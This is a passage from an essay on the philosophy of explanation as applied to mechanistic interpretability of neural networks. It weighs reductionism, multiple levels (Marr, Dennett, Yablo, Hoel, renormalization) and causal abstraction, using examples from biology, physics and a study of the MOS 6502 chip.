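A neural network does have a bottom level for these purposes, which is its arithmetic. But if causal power drained down to that level, it would still undermine interpretability research. A circuit supervenes on parameters and activations just as honesty does, so a principle that stops honesty from causing anything also stops circuits from causing anything. Anyone who uses Kim's argument against high-level explanations of networks must also give up explanations in terms of features and circuits.

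Kim's account of reduction is more useful to reductionists. He drops Nagel's requirement to derive laws using bridge principles and describes three steps. To reduce the gene, a scientist first defines it by its causal role, which is to transmit characteristics from parents to offspring. She then finds what plays that role, which is DNA. Finally, she explains how DNA does this. Several things may play the same role, so Kim regards the argument from multiple realization as irrelevant.

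An induction head fits this scheme well. Researchers define it by the job it does, find the attention heads that do that job in a particular model, and then explain how the heads' parameters let them do it. But the first step uses a higher-level concept. Similarly, geneticists worked out what genes do by breeding peas and fruit flies, decades before anyone identified DNA as the genetic material. So Kim gives a good answer to the claim that parts cannot explain a higher-level pattern, but on his own account someone must describe the pattern before the reduction can start.

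### Sober on depth and generality

Putnam said that an atomic account of why the square peg fits only the square hole is a terrible explanation, or no explanation at all. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that an account that explains too much still explains. It would be a mistake to say that the peg fails to go through the round hole because it is green, since the colour makes no causal difference. The atoms do make a difference, so citing them helps explain the result even if a listener doesn't want to hear about them.

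Sober's better example is smoking. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂, and that each carries its own risk of lung cancer. The risk for smokers in general is then a weighted average:

P(cancer | smoking) = P(cancer | A₁) × P(A₁ | smoking) + P(cancer | A₂) × P(A₂ | smoking)

Suppose 60 per cent of smokers inhale A₁, which carries a 20 per cent risk of cancer, and the rest inhale A₂, which carries a 5 per cent risk. The overall risk is 14 per cent, but once we know which carcinogen a smoker inhaled, her risk is either 20 or 5 per cent. "She smoked" is a true explanation of a patient's cancer and covers every smoker. "She inhaled A₁" covers fewer people, but it gives a more accurate probability and may help a doctor choose a treatment if the two substances tend to cause different tumours.

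Sober concludes that generality and depth are both virtues in an explanation and that no objective rule ranks one above the other. He therefore rejects both the reductionist claim that lower-level explanations are always better and the opposing claim that they are always worse. He calls the choice a matter of taste, but in his own example there can be good reasons for it. An oncologist has good reason to want the chemistry of how smoking causes cancer, while a government planning a campaign against smoking has good reason to leave it out.

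Sober argues that a higher-level law can follow from a long list of lower-level ones. Fodor had objected that "P₁ or P₂ or P₃" is not a proper kind, so a statement about it cannot be a law. Sober replies that "water boils above 100°C" also covers a list of cases (101°C, 102°C and so on), and people still accept it as a law. He admits that water boils by the same process at all those temperatures, whereas shell beads and cheques work quite differently, but he doesn't see why this difference should stop the list from explaining the law.

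Sober also notes that some antireductionists have changed the subject and now say that lower-level science fails to "capture" patterns. Saying that pineapples and prime numbers are each "a pineapple or a prime number" doesn't tell us what they have in common, and a list of physical arrangements may be no better at describing what all money has in common. Sober leaves open whether this is right, but he argues that describing a pattern is different from explaining it, so physics could explain a pattern even if it failed to describe it.

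His last argument concerns what he calls causal completeness:

P(what happens next | physical facts and higher-level facts now) = P(what happens next | physical facts now)

This follows if the physical facts fix all the others, as Putnam and Fodor generally allow. It is plainly true of a neural network. For someone who has the parameters, the activations and the input, learning that the model is "being honest" does not improve the prediction of the next token. But knowing only that a model is honest is not enough to predict what it will say next, because two models that both count as honest can say different things.

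Sober, though, uses "can explain" to mean "can explain in principle". His argument therefore weakens the complaint about missing patterns but doesn't address the complaints about length or difficulty. He also notes that a reductionist can look for causes outside a person's body, since what someone believes may depend on their surroundings and history. A physicist can include these outside causes, but a researcher who studies only a finished network cannot.

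### Features as cells rather than quarks

Interpretability researchers reply more directly that the war comparison uses the wrong level of explanation, because they do not try to explain a network one multiplication at a time. GPT-3, for example, has 9,216 attention heads, each with about six million parameters, so an account of what one head does is already far above the level of the smallest parts.

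Chris Olah and five colleagues gave the programme its best-known statement in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits", published in the online journal *Distill* in March 2020. They observed that sciences have sometimes changed completely when people looked more closely, as biology did when microscopes revealed cells. They claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that features connect to form circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. In one image classifier, they found a unit for cars that drew on units for wheels, windows and car bodies.

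Olah and his colleagues called these claims speculative and compared them with three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann published in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the other, that cells form the way crystals do, was badly wrong.

Neel Nanda still uses the comparison with biology, but to set more modest expectations. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that mechanistic interpretability is an attempt at "the biology of AI". Training nudges a network towards better performance trillions of times, much as evolution does with organisms, and both produce intricate things that nobody designed. Biology lacks the elegant laws of physics, and biologists are nowhere near understanding everything in a human body, but they have learned many useful things. Nanda said he used to see a low chance that the field would be "an incredibly big deal" and now sees a high chance that it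 will be of medium importance.

The weak point in the comparison is that features have no visible edge. Schwann could see cells under a microscope, and biologists can agree on where a cell ends because it has a membrane. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers who look for features with a sparse autoencoder have to assume that few features are active at once and that each is a direction in activation space. If a network stores some of its information in another way, the autoencoder will still produce a dictionary, and some entries may reflect the method more than the network.

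Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who are sympathetic to the field, compare features to subatomic particles, mainly because researchers have to infer both rather than observe them directly. But they later raise the possibility that interpretability will yield explanations at the scale of quantum mechanics, which would not obviously answer questions more like those of chemistry, biology or social science.

Even if features are like cells, cells are not much better than quarks for explaining a war, though they are the right level for explaining anaemia. The reply is strong for questions such as why a model outputs "Rome" rather than "Paris", where a few internal components make most of the difference, but much weaker for questions such as why an AI agent abandoned its instructions after a week of work.

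### A system that researchers can rerun

Researchers can change any number in a neural network and run it again, whereas historians can only guess what would have happened if Lord Halifax had become prime minister in 1940. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare these researchers to a physicist who could see every subatomic particle with the naked eye and move each atom at will. Nanda calls this access an enormous advantage.

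The best evidence that access is not enough comes from *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, an old computer chip that powered the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the silicon and worked out how all 3,510 of the main transistors were connected. Their simulation of the chip yields about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used it to run the first ten seconds of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

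They first tested the effects of damage, as neuroscientists often do. They fixed each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, for 1,560 it stopped all three games, and for 186 it stopped exactly one. Each of those 186 belongs to some simple device, such as a circuit that adds two binary digits, which the opening of one game needed and the others did not. None is specialised for a particular game such as Donkey Kong, although the result could be read that way.

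Jonas and Kording then treated each transistor's switch from off to on as if it were a neuron firing. Some transistors' switching rates closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although the ones they examined had no direct role in setting brightness. When they averaged the activity over regions of the chip, they found rhythms that resembled brain waves but were by-products of the computation. Finally, they recorded all 3,510 transistors at once and summarised the activity as six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading from memory and writing to it. These findings were correct, but they did not explain how the chip computes.

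Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation would look like, because students of electrical engineering learn it. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and uses its arithmetic unit to change the contents of its registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and the gates consist of transistors. None of the analyses recovered this hierarchy.

Jonas and Kording blame the methods and do not conclude that the chip is beyond understanding. Starting a game uses many kinds of computation at once, so damaging a part reveals little about what the part does. Making the chip repeat a single mathematical operation would have helped. The method that produced the six signals could find only linear relationships and could not represent parts within parts, and nobody looked for adders.

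The study is strong evidence against the idea that complete data is enough for understanding. It is much weaker evidence against explanation by parts, since the textbook account that the analyses failed to recover is itself an explanation by parts. Interpretability researchers also have some tools that Jonas and Kording lacked, such as pairs of prompts that differ in one word, which come close to isolating a single computation. In other ways their job is harder. Engineers designed the 6502 with adders in it, but nobody has a list of what a language model contains. If deleting a component makes a model stop refusing dangerous requests, a researcher has to consider whether the component does something more general that refusal depends on, like the transistors whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong from running.

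### What training selects for

Training selects a network's parameters for their contribution to good predictions, whereas nobody selected the particles of 1939 to help the Allies win. This selection gives researchers a reason to expect some order inside the network.

A language model has far too few parameters to store an answer for every possible text. Training is therefore more likely to keep a component that helps with many inputs than one that helps with a single input, and it can improve the component each time it helps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain this in terms of compression. An equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce a long table of a swinging pendulum's positions. The world contains many such regularities, and text about the world reflects them. A network trained on randomised data can memorise it but never learns to generalise. So if a network performs well on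 examples it has never seen, it must contain something more compact than a list of answers.

This is a good argument that networks contain structure, but the comparison with evolution also gives a reason to doubt that people can follow that structure. Nanda himself says that nothing in training or evolution favors results that humans can understand.

Selection can produce strange results. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used simulated evolution to configure a reprogrammable chip to tell a low tone from a high one. The best configurations produced the next generation, and after a few thousand generations the chip did this almost perfectly. Some of the parts it needed had no wired connection to the output. They apparently influenced the rest of the circuit through physical side effects that a human engineer would have tried to eliminate. Superposition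 in neural networks is a similar case, although software can't exploit stray electrical effects. Overlapping features make a small network more accurate but harder to interpret.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide the concepts that a machine uses but humans don't understand into two kinds. People could learn the merely unfamiliar ones with effort, but "alien concepts" might be impossible to translate into human terms. If a model's behaviour depends heavily on alien concepts, mechanistic interpretability may be fundamentally limited, however good its tools become.

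Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that this is not so the *principle of explanatory optimism*. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence of the relevant kind, and in its weak form, most of the important behaviour. Both forms allow the humans plenty of time, concise explanations, memory aids and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no argument for either form, and they do not define "most" or the class of intelligences the principle covers. They do argue that the field depends on the weak form, and that a convincing case against it should lead interpretability researchers to reconsider what they work on.

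Encouraging evidence from chess suggests that at least some superhuman concepts are unfamiliar to people but can be learned. Nanda told 80,000 Hours how Lisa Schut, Been Kim and their colleagues studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays far better than any human. They found positions that AlphaZero could solve but grandmasters could not, extracted a concept it relied on, and built a course to teach that concept. The grandmasters, who included former world champions, felt that they had learned something new.

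But Nanda knew of no other case, called the work "a big pain" and suspected that chess is easier than most subjects. The researchers could also report only on concepts they managed to teach. For now, explanatory optimism is a reasonable bet for people who want to find out how far it holds, but it is too uncertain to support a guarantee. Even if an explanation small enough for a person to understand does exist, someone would still have to find it.

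### Explaining in steps

The remaining reply is that reductionists can explain the whole one level at a time, rather than going straight to it from the smallest parts. Biologists explain sickle-cell disease this way. A mutation changes one of the 146 amino acids in a part of the haemoglobin molecule. The altered molecules stick together in long fibres when they give up their oxygen. The fibres stiffen red blood cells and bend them into a sickle shape, and the stiff cells block small blood vessels, causing pain and organ damage.

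Each step in this explanation uses only a little of the detail in the step below. To understand why the cells block vessels, a physiologist has to know that they are stiff, but not where their atoms are. This answers the complaints about length and difficulty well, because no step is very long and nobody has to hold all of them in mind in full detail. The textbook account of the 6502 works the same way. Interpretability researchers hope to go from parameters to features, then to circuits, and then to larger groups of components and the behaviour of the whole model.

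But a usable step may not exist at every point. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that low-level explanations may be difficult or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones, although they think this limit can be overcome. Biologists were lucky that a change in one amino acid has such a simple effect on the shape of a cell. If the effect had depended on thousands of small interactions between molecules, they would have had no short explanation to give the physiologist.

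Errors can also build up. If each of four steps accounts for 90 per cent of what happens at the next level, and the omissions are independent, the whole chain accounts for about 66 per cent (0.9⁴). Biologists can check their chains against patients at every stage and correct them, and interpretability researchers would have to do the same with the model's behaviour.

The steps also continue beyond the model. People mostly use systems in which other software picks tokens from the model's predictions, runs tools and sometimes passes messages between several models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare groups of AI agents to markets and flocks of birds, which are hard to understand by analysing their members one at a time. Explaining such a system also requires facts about the software and the other agents.

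A chain of this kind also leaves out causes outside the system, even when it is complete. The sickle-cell mutation is common in parts of Africa because people who inherit it from only one parent are less likely to die of malaria, and nobody could discover this by following the mutation's effects from molecule to cell to patient.

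## Explanation at more than one level

A third position in the debate over neural networks is that the right level of explanation depends on the question. Its supporters agree with reductionists that the parameters and the input fix what a network does, and with the critics that a description of the smallest parts is often a bad explanation. They generalise from cases like sickle-cell disease, where a doctor treating a patient and an epidemiologist asking why the mutation is common in parts of Africa need different explanations, although the same molecules are involved.

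Almost anyone can accept that a system can be explained at more than one level. This position becomes interesting only when it includes a method for telling which level suits which question, and neuroscientists, philosophers and physicists have proposed several.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. In *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information:

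- The *computational* level covers what the machine computes, and why that is the appropriate thing to compute.
- The *algorithmic* level covers how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other.
- The *implementation* level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

Nanda's small network for modular addition, which adds using trigonometry, shows the difference between the levels. Suppose it was trained on a twelve-hour clock. At the computational level, it adds hours because training rewarded it for doing so. One algorithm for this turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For 9 + 5, it adds 270 degrees and 150 degrees to get 420, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The implementation is the parameters, the matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them.

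In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks get the same answers with a different algorithm, which in effect finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the clock face. For 9 and 5 that point lies towards 7 o'clock, and doubling 7 gives 14, or 2 o'clock. The method fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 9 and 3, because the halfway point is then the centre of the clock and has no direction. The networks get round this by using several differently numbered clock faces at once, but their answers are still less confident for some pairs than for others. Predicting which pairs requires knowing the algorithm.

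Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply Marr's scheme to neural networks in general. They observe that, formally, we already know essentially everything about the implementation level, so the gaps in our knowledge are at the other two levels.

Marr's levels distinguish what a system computes, the steps it follows, and how those steps are implemented. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, warn against the common mistake of treating these levels as sizes, with neurons at the bottom and behaviour at the top. Neurons, circuits and whole modules are all finer or coarser divisions of the implementation, so a researcher can map every circuit without explaining what the network computes or by what steps. The war comparison, however, is entirely about size. A war doesn't compute anything, so Marr's question about what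 a system computes and why doesn't apply to it, whereas for a trained network that question usually has an answer.

In their second example, a language model's recall of facts, Vilas and colleagues use four levels, as Marr did in earlier work with Tomaso Poggio. At the computational level, a fact has three parts, such as France, capital and Paris, and the model has to supply the third when given the other two. A candidate algorithm raises the scores of words associated with France (Paris, wine, the euro) and those associated with capitals (Paris, Rome, Tokyo), then outputs the word with the highest total. The extra level describes the basic operations that make up the algorithm. The operation here is a kind of memory in which one vector, the key, detects a pattern in the input and a paired vector, the value, contributes the associated information. The implementation is whatever performs this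 operation, which could be the attention heads or the layers of neurons between them.

### Finding a part and finding a mechanism

Biologists often explain something by describing the mechanism that produces it. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers in this tradition generally try to capture how scientists use the word "mechanism" rather than give necessary and sufficient conditions.

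In a mechanism drawn as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and Machamer and colleagues say that a missing arrow leaves a gap in the explanation. They illustrate this with the discovery of how cells make proteins, which are chains of amino acids in a particular order. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that showed where the energy came from and, correctly, where in the cell the chain formed, but it showed nothing that would put the amino acids in order.

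In 1954 James Watson proposed an answer adapted from the physicist George Gamow. He suggested that RNA has holes of different shapes along its length, that each amino acid drops into the hole that fits it, and that neighbouring amino acids then bond. This supplied the missing activity and was easy to understand, but it was wrong. Biologists found that most of the RNA in cells is very similar across species, while the DNA is very different, so the holes could not vary enough to account for all the different proteins. The order of the amino acids comes from a separate messenger RNA, whose bases pair with those of small molecules that each carry one amino acid. Machamer and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make something intelligible without being correct.

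Vilas and colleagues think that many interpretability studies stop roughly where Zamecnik did in 1953. Researchers delete or replace activations until they find a component that affects the behaviour, and present that component as the explanation. If removing an attention head stops a model from refusing dangerous requests, researchers know where something important happens, but they may not know what the head detects, what it passes on, or how the rest of the network turns that into a refusal. Vilas and colleagues cite a study of factual recall in which locating the layers that carried a fact didn't tell researchers where to edit the model to change it. One possible reason is that the researchers had misdescribed what those layers do.

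*Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kästner and Crook, gives an example of what the missing step can add. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on it. A method that highlights the influential parts of the picture would point to the label but would not explain why the word outweighed the fruit. Researchers looking inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which gave them reason to expect the same mistake with other objects and labels. This explanation refers to neurons, but it leaves out most of CLIP's neurons and nearly all its arithmetic.

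The demand for a complete mechanism can also go too far. Machamer and colleagues allow for *sketches*, with known gaps that researchers hope to fill, and Vilas and colleagues agree that these are useful. They are more critical of attempts to map all the brain's connections in the hope that explanations of thought would emerge. They say researchers promised too much. Neuroscientists had long known which brain areas process speech, but they understood each area's function better only after someone proposed possible steps in that processing.

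### Mechanisms inside mechanisms

A sodium channel opening is part of the mechanism by which a neuron fires, and firing is part of the mechanism by which one neuron signals to another. Machamer and colleagues say that each field follows such a series down only to the parts it regards as unproblematic for its purposes, so molecular biologists seldom go below molecules and chemical bonds to quantum mechanics. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the same idea to neural networks, where the lowest level worth describing depends on what people want the explanation for.

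Rabiza also shows how easily networks satisfy the definition of a mechanism. An image classifier starts with an image and a set of parameters, performs activities such as filtering and pooling, and finishes with a probability for each label. But this description fits every classifier of the same design, including an untrained one. An explanation of why a particular trained network labels a picture as a cat has to refer to parts that training produced.

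*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* uses the idea of nested mechanisms to criticise the search for a single correct way to divide a network into parts, which it calls the One True Decomposition. For instance, features split when researchers train sparse autoencoders with larger dictionaries. One feature for legal text in a small dictionary might become separate features for contracts and court judgments in a larger one. Researchers often treat this as a sign that they have not yet found the true features. On the nested view, both dictionaries could be right, just as an anatomist and a cell biologist can both be right about the liver, and the better one is whichever is more useful for prediction, intervention and understanding in the case at hand.

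Ayonrinde and Jaburi are less pluralist. They argue that a network's learned structure contains a unique idealised explanation of its behaviour, against which we can judge proposed explanations. But they also say that the best explanation for a person depends on that person's concepts and goals. The two papers could both be right if there is one set of facts about how a network computes and many useful ways to summarise them.

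*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* concludes that researchers can safely dismiss Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist, because a low-level mechanism is no more real or important than a higher-level one. This shows that someone looking for mechanisms need not favour the smallest parts, but it answers only part of the charge. Hendrycks and Hiscott also claim that the mechanisms researchers have pursued are too numerous and tangled to be worth the effort, and a point about the concept of a mechanism can't settle that.

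### Red, scarlet and the pigeon

In "Mental Causation" (1992), the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon that pecks at anything red. It sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. Being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it was more specific than necessary, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. Being coloured was not enough, since the pigeon ignores blue. Yablo says that causes should be *proportional* to their effects, which here means that the cause is the triangle's being red.

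Yablo was replying to arguments like Kim's, which hold that a lower-level cause leaves nothing for a higher-level one to cause. Scarlet is a way of being red, so saying that scarlet made the pigeon peck does not rule out saying that red did. James Woodward later put the idea in terms of interventions. On his account, a good description of a cause specifies which changes to it would change the effect and leaves out distinctions that would make no difference.

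Suppose a language model refuses a request for instructions to make a nerve gas. The exact wording of the request is too specific to explain the refusal, because the model would also have refused a paraphrase. The fact that the request concerned a chemical is too general, because the model will explain table salt. The fact that the user asked for help making a weapon is about right. Causes inside the network can also be too specific or too general. The full set of activations is far too specific. If the model refuses whenever its activations lie far enough along a certain direction, then the fact that they do is proportional to the refusal. This is a fact about features rather than single parameters or the model's character.

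One question about the war is why Britain did not run out of food and fuel. The positions of particular ships are too specific an answer, and the fact that Britain had a navy is too general, because it also had one in 1941, when the danger was serious. A proportional answer is that by 1943 Allied shipyards were launching merchant ships faster than submarines sank them. But if the question is why a particular tanker in a convoy sank, its position that night may be the right cause to cite.

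Proportionality therefore doesn't always favour high-level causes. It also depends on which alternatives one considers, as the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall has argued. If the only targets the pigeon could have seen were scarlet or cyan, then "scarlet rather than cyan" separates pecking from not pecking just as well as "red" does. This is a practical problem for interpretability, because a researcher who tests a model only on questions about explosives and questions about cooking might conclude that it refuses anything that mentions a chemical. The researcher would find the mistake only by trying more kinds of request.

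### Dennett's real patterns

Proportionality concerns single causes, whereas Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asks when a whole higher-level description counts as describing something real. He begins with a picture of 900 dots, in which blocks of ten black columns alternate with blocks of ten white ones, and some dots have been flipped at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. It can also be sent as a short rule and a list of exceptions. Naming one dot in 900 takes ten bits, so listing nine flipped dots takes 90 bits. Dennett proposes that a pattern exists in data if there is a more efficient description than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

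People often want a description that allows some errors. Dennett imagines two gamblers betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule that is often wrong, and Brown uses a complicated one that is wrong less often. Brown says his pattern is more real, but Jones can reply that his own rule makes him just as rich with less work. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how serious errors are and how much effort one can put into calculation.

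One of his examples uses the Game of Life, the grid of cells in which gliders appear. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of gliders and other patterns on a grid of about ten trillion cells. Anyone who knew that the patterns formed a chess computer could predict its next move by thinking about chess, which would be far quicker than updating every cell. In the same way, it is easy to predict that a person will duck when someone throws a brick at them, but hopeless to work this out from the photons that reach their eyes. Anyone who knew in June 1940 that Churchill expected a German invasion could have predicted that he would keep most of his fighter squadrons at home.

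One can apply Dennett's test to refusals using rough numbers. If a model receives a million prompts and refuses half of them, recording each outcome separately takes a million bits. If the rule "it refuses requests for help with serious harm" is right 97 per cent of the time, recording the exceptions efficiently takes about 0.19 bits per prompt, or 190,000 bits in all. This saves 810,000 bits, or about 100 kilobytes. The rule describes a real pattern if a program that can apply it, including whatever it needs to recognise serious harm, is smaller than 100 kilobytes. With a hundred million prompts, the limit would be about ten megabytes. A second researcher might notice that many of the exceptions are requests written as poems, and write a longer rule with fewer errors.

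However, a real pattern in a model's behavior need not match any single structure inside the model. Fodor thought that talk of beliefs describes something real only if the same pattern also exists, more cleanly, in the structures of the brain. Dennett replies that a regular pattern can be the combined effect of a great many small causes, none of which resembles it. If Fodor's picture is right about refusals, researchers should expect to find a component that represents harm, whereas on Dennett's the rule could be accurate even if many small influences produce the refusals. Researchers can only tell which picture fits a given model by looking inside it.

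Interpreters also risk seeing patterns that they have put there themselves, since a complicated enough code lets them read almost anything into a set of numbers. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, under which a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern.

### A measure of causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to measure when a higher level is better for describing causes. He and his colleagues Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced the measure in 2013, using a quantity called *effective information*. To calculate it, one sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and asks how much the starting state tells one about the next state. If pᵢⱼ is the probability that state i leads to state j, and p̄ⱼ is the average of that probability over all starting states,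 then

effective information = the average over i of Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / p̄ⱼ)

Take a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves to one of those seven at random (possibly the same one), and from the eighth it stays where it is. Over all starting states, each state is the next state one time in eight. Starting in one of the first seven raises the probability of each of those seven from 1/8 to 1/7, which is worth log₂(8/7), or 0.193 bits. Starting in the eighth makes the next state certain, which is worth log₂(8), or 3 bits. So the effective information is

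⅞ × 0.193 + ⅛ × 3 ≈ 0.54 bits

We can group the first seven states into a single state, A, and call the eighth B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. Each outcome has a probability of one half until we know the starting state, which makes the outcome certain, so the effective information is log₂(2), or 1 bit. Hoel calls such an increase *causal emergence*. In "When the Map Is Better Than the Territory" (2017), he argued that a higher-level description can in this sense contain more causal information than the detailed one.

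But the two calculations use different interventions. With eight states, the experimenter puts the system in the eighth state one time in eight. With two, the experimenter puts it in B, which is the same state, half the time. If both descriptions use the same interventions, the difference disappears:

| How often the experimenter chooses the eighth state | Eight-state description | Two-state description |
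|---|---|---|
| One time in eight | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In general, when the interventions match, merging states can lose information about what happens next but can never add any. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee (2022) trace several problems with Hoel's measure to its averaging and to its even spread of interventions, and they say this spread has nothing to do with the system under study. Hoel's defence is that engineers get the most out of a noisy telephone line by choosing a good set of inputs, and that a higher-level description does something similar.

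The example does show that the two-state description loses no predictive information, because knowing which of the first seven states the system is in does not help to predict anything. This is a good reason to use the higher level, but it is a weaker claim than Hoel's original one.

In 2022 Hoel and Renzo Comolatti reported cases of causal emergence under more than a dozen other measures of causation. Hoel's revised theory, *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), is based on the degree to which each state is sufficient and necessary for the next. It divides a system's causal workings among its levels according to what each adds, instead of selecting a single best level as the earlier version did. This fits better with the idea that several levels can be useful, but calculating each level's contribution still requires choosing which alternatives to compare.

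For a neural network, the choice of interventions matters a great deal. Setting a thousand activations to random values mostly produces combinations that no real text would produce. A level of description that works well for those combinations might work poorly for the prompts people actually write, or vice versa.

### Coarse-graining

Physicists have the most successful methods for moving between levels. *Coarse-graining* means replacing many small variables with fewer large ones, such as describing a gas by its pressure. *Renormalization* means doing this repeatedly and tracking how the laws change.

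A row of tiny magnets gives a simple example. Each magnet points up or down, and heat jostles them, but neighbours agree 90 per cent of the time. Now ignore every second magnet. Two magnets that were two places apart are now neighbours, and they agree if both links between them agree or both disagree:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

The thinned-out row obeys the same kind of law as the original, with 82 per cent in place of 90. Repeating the step gives 70 per cent, then 58, then 51. At a large enough scale, the magnets point at random for any initial figure below 100 per cent. One can therefore conclude, without tracking any individual magnet, that a row of this kind cannot form a large magnet at any temperature above absolute zero.

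In three dimensions, there is a critical temperature at which the law stops changing as one zooms out, and most of the differences between materials shrink at each step. As a result, some magnets follow the same mathematical laws as a fluid at its critical point, though their atoms have little in common. This is a case of multiple realization that physicists can explain, because they can calculate which details matter at large scales and show why the rest do not.

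Several researchers hope to do the same for neural networks. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin track how the statistics of a network's activations change from layer to layer. When the layers are extremely wide, a few averages describe these statistics almost completely, and the ratio of depth to width controls how far a real network departs from that description. Lauren Greenspan and Dmitry Vaintrob have proposed using renormalization for interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. They add, crediting the researcher Nora Belrose, that one must also choose how to measure precision.

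So far this work has explained more about networks in general than about what any one of them has learned. Nobody has yet used coarse-graining to explain, for example, why a large language model refuses one request and grants another. One difficulty is that in the simplest version of the theory, infinitely wide networks do not learn new features, and features are what interpretability researchers most want to understand. Another is deciding what to merge. Physicists can group magnets that are close together, but the neurons in a layer have no such arrangement, so researchers have to group them by what the neurons do, which is what the researchers are trying to find out.

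Ayonrinde and Jaburi's warning that low-level explanations may not convert into higher-level ones applies here too. They are writing about features, which they count as low-level compared with the circuits built from them. As an example from physics, they say it is not known in general whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics. One obstacle is that Newton's laws work equally well backwards in time. Milk could separate from a cup of coffee without breaking any of them, but this would violate the second law of thermodynamics. To rule this out, physicists add an assumption about how the molecules start out.

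A complete list of a model's features and circuits might need a similar addition, such as facts about what its users ask. Researchers may also have to work from both ends, as biologists did with proteins. Zamecnik and other biochemists started from energy and enzymes, while Watson and the molecular biologists started from the genetic information the cell had to pass on. Looking back in 1999, Zamecnik compared the two groups to teams building a transcontinental railway, one from San Francisco and the other from the middle of the country.

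## Whether a high-level explanation can be tested against a network's parts

A high-level account of a neural network can predict its outputs correctly even though the network takes quite different steps from the ones described, so it can be hard to tell whether the account matches what the network's parts do. Similarly, Watson's theory about holes in RNA explained how amino acids could fall into order, but cells contain no such holes. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) warn interpretability researchers against such "just-so" stories and set out a mathematical theory for telling them apart from faithful accounts.

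To test a high-level explanation against a network's parts, a researcher has to interfere with the calculation partway through, because different methods can produce the same outputs. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might compute a + b and then add c, or compute b + c and then add a. Both methods always give the same answer, so the outputs can't show which one the network uses.

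### Intervening at two levels

A *causal model* is a list of variables, with a rule for each that fixes its value from the values of others. The hypothesis that the network starts with a + b is a small causal model with three inputs and two rules:

S = a + b

output = S + c

The network is also a causal model, whose variables are its activations and whose rules are the arithmetic that computes them. Intervening on either model means setting a variable to some value, regardless of what its rule would have given, and then recalculating everything that depends on it.

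Comparing the models requires a map τ (tau), which translates the network's activations into values of a, b, c, S and the output. It also requires a matching map ω (omega), which translates interventions on the network into interventions on the small model. The small model is a *causal abstraction* of the network if, for every intervention i that the maps cover,

τ(result of running the network with i) = result of running the small model with ω(i)

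Causal abstraction requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then making it in the small model. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced a condition of this kind in 2017 for causal models in general. Researchers have also used causal abstraction to analyse weather patterns and human brains.

The map can combine several neurons into one high-level variable. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give an example in which two neurons compare the numbers x₁ and x₂. One computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the other max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero when the numbers are equal, and otherwise exactly one is positive. The pair therefore represents whether the numbers are equal, but neither neuron does so alone, since the first, for example, is also zero when x₁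 is smaller.

### Swapping part of a calculation

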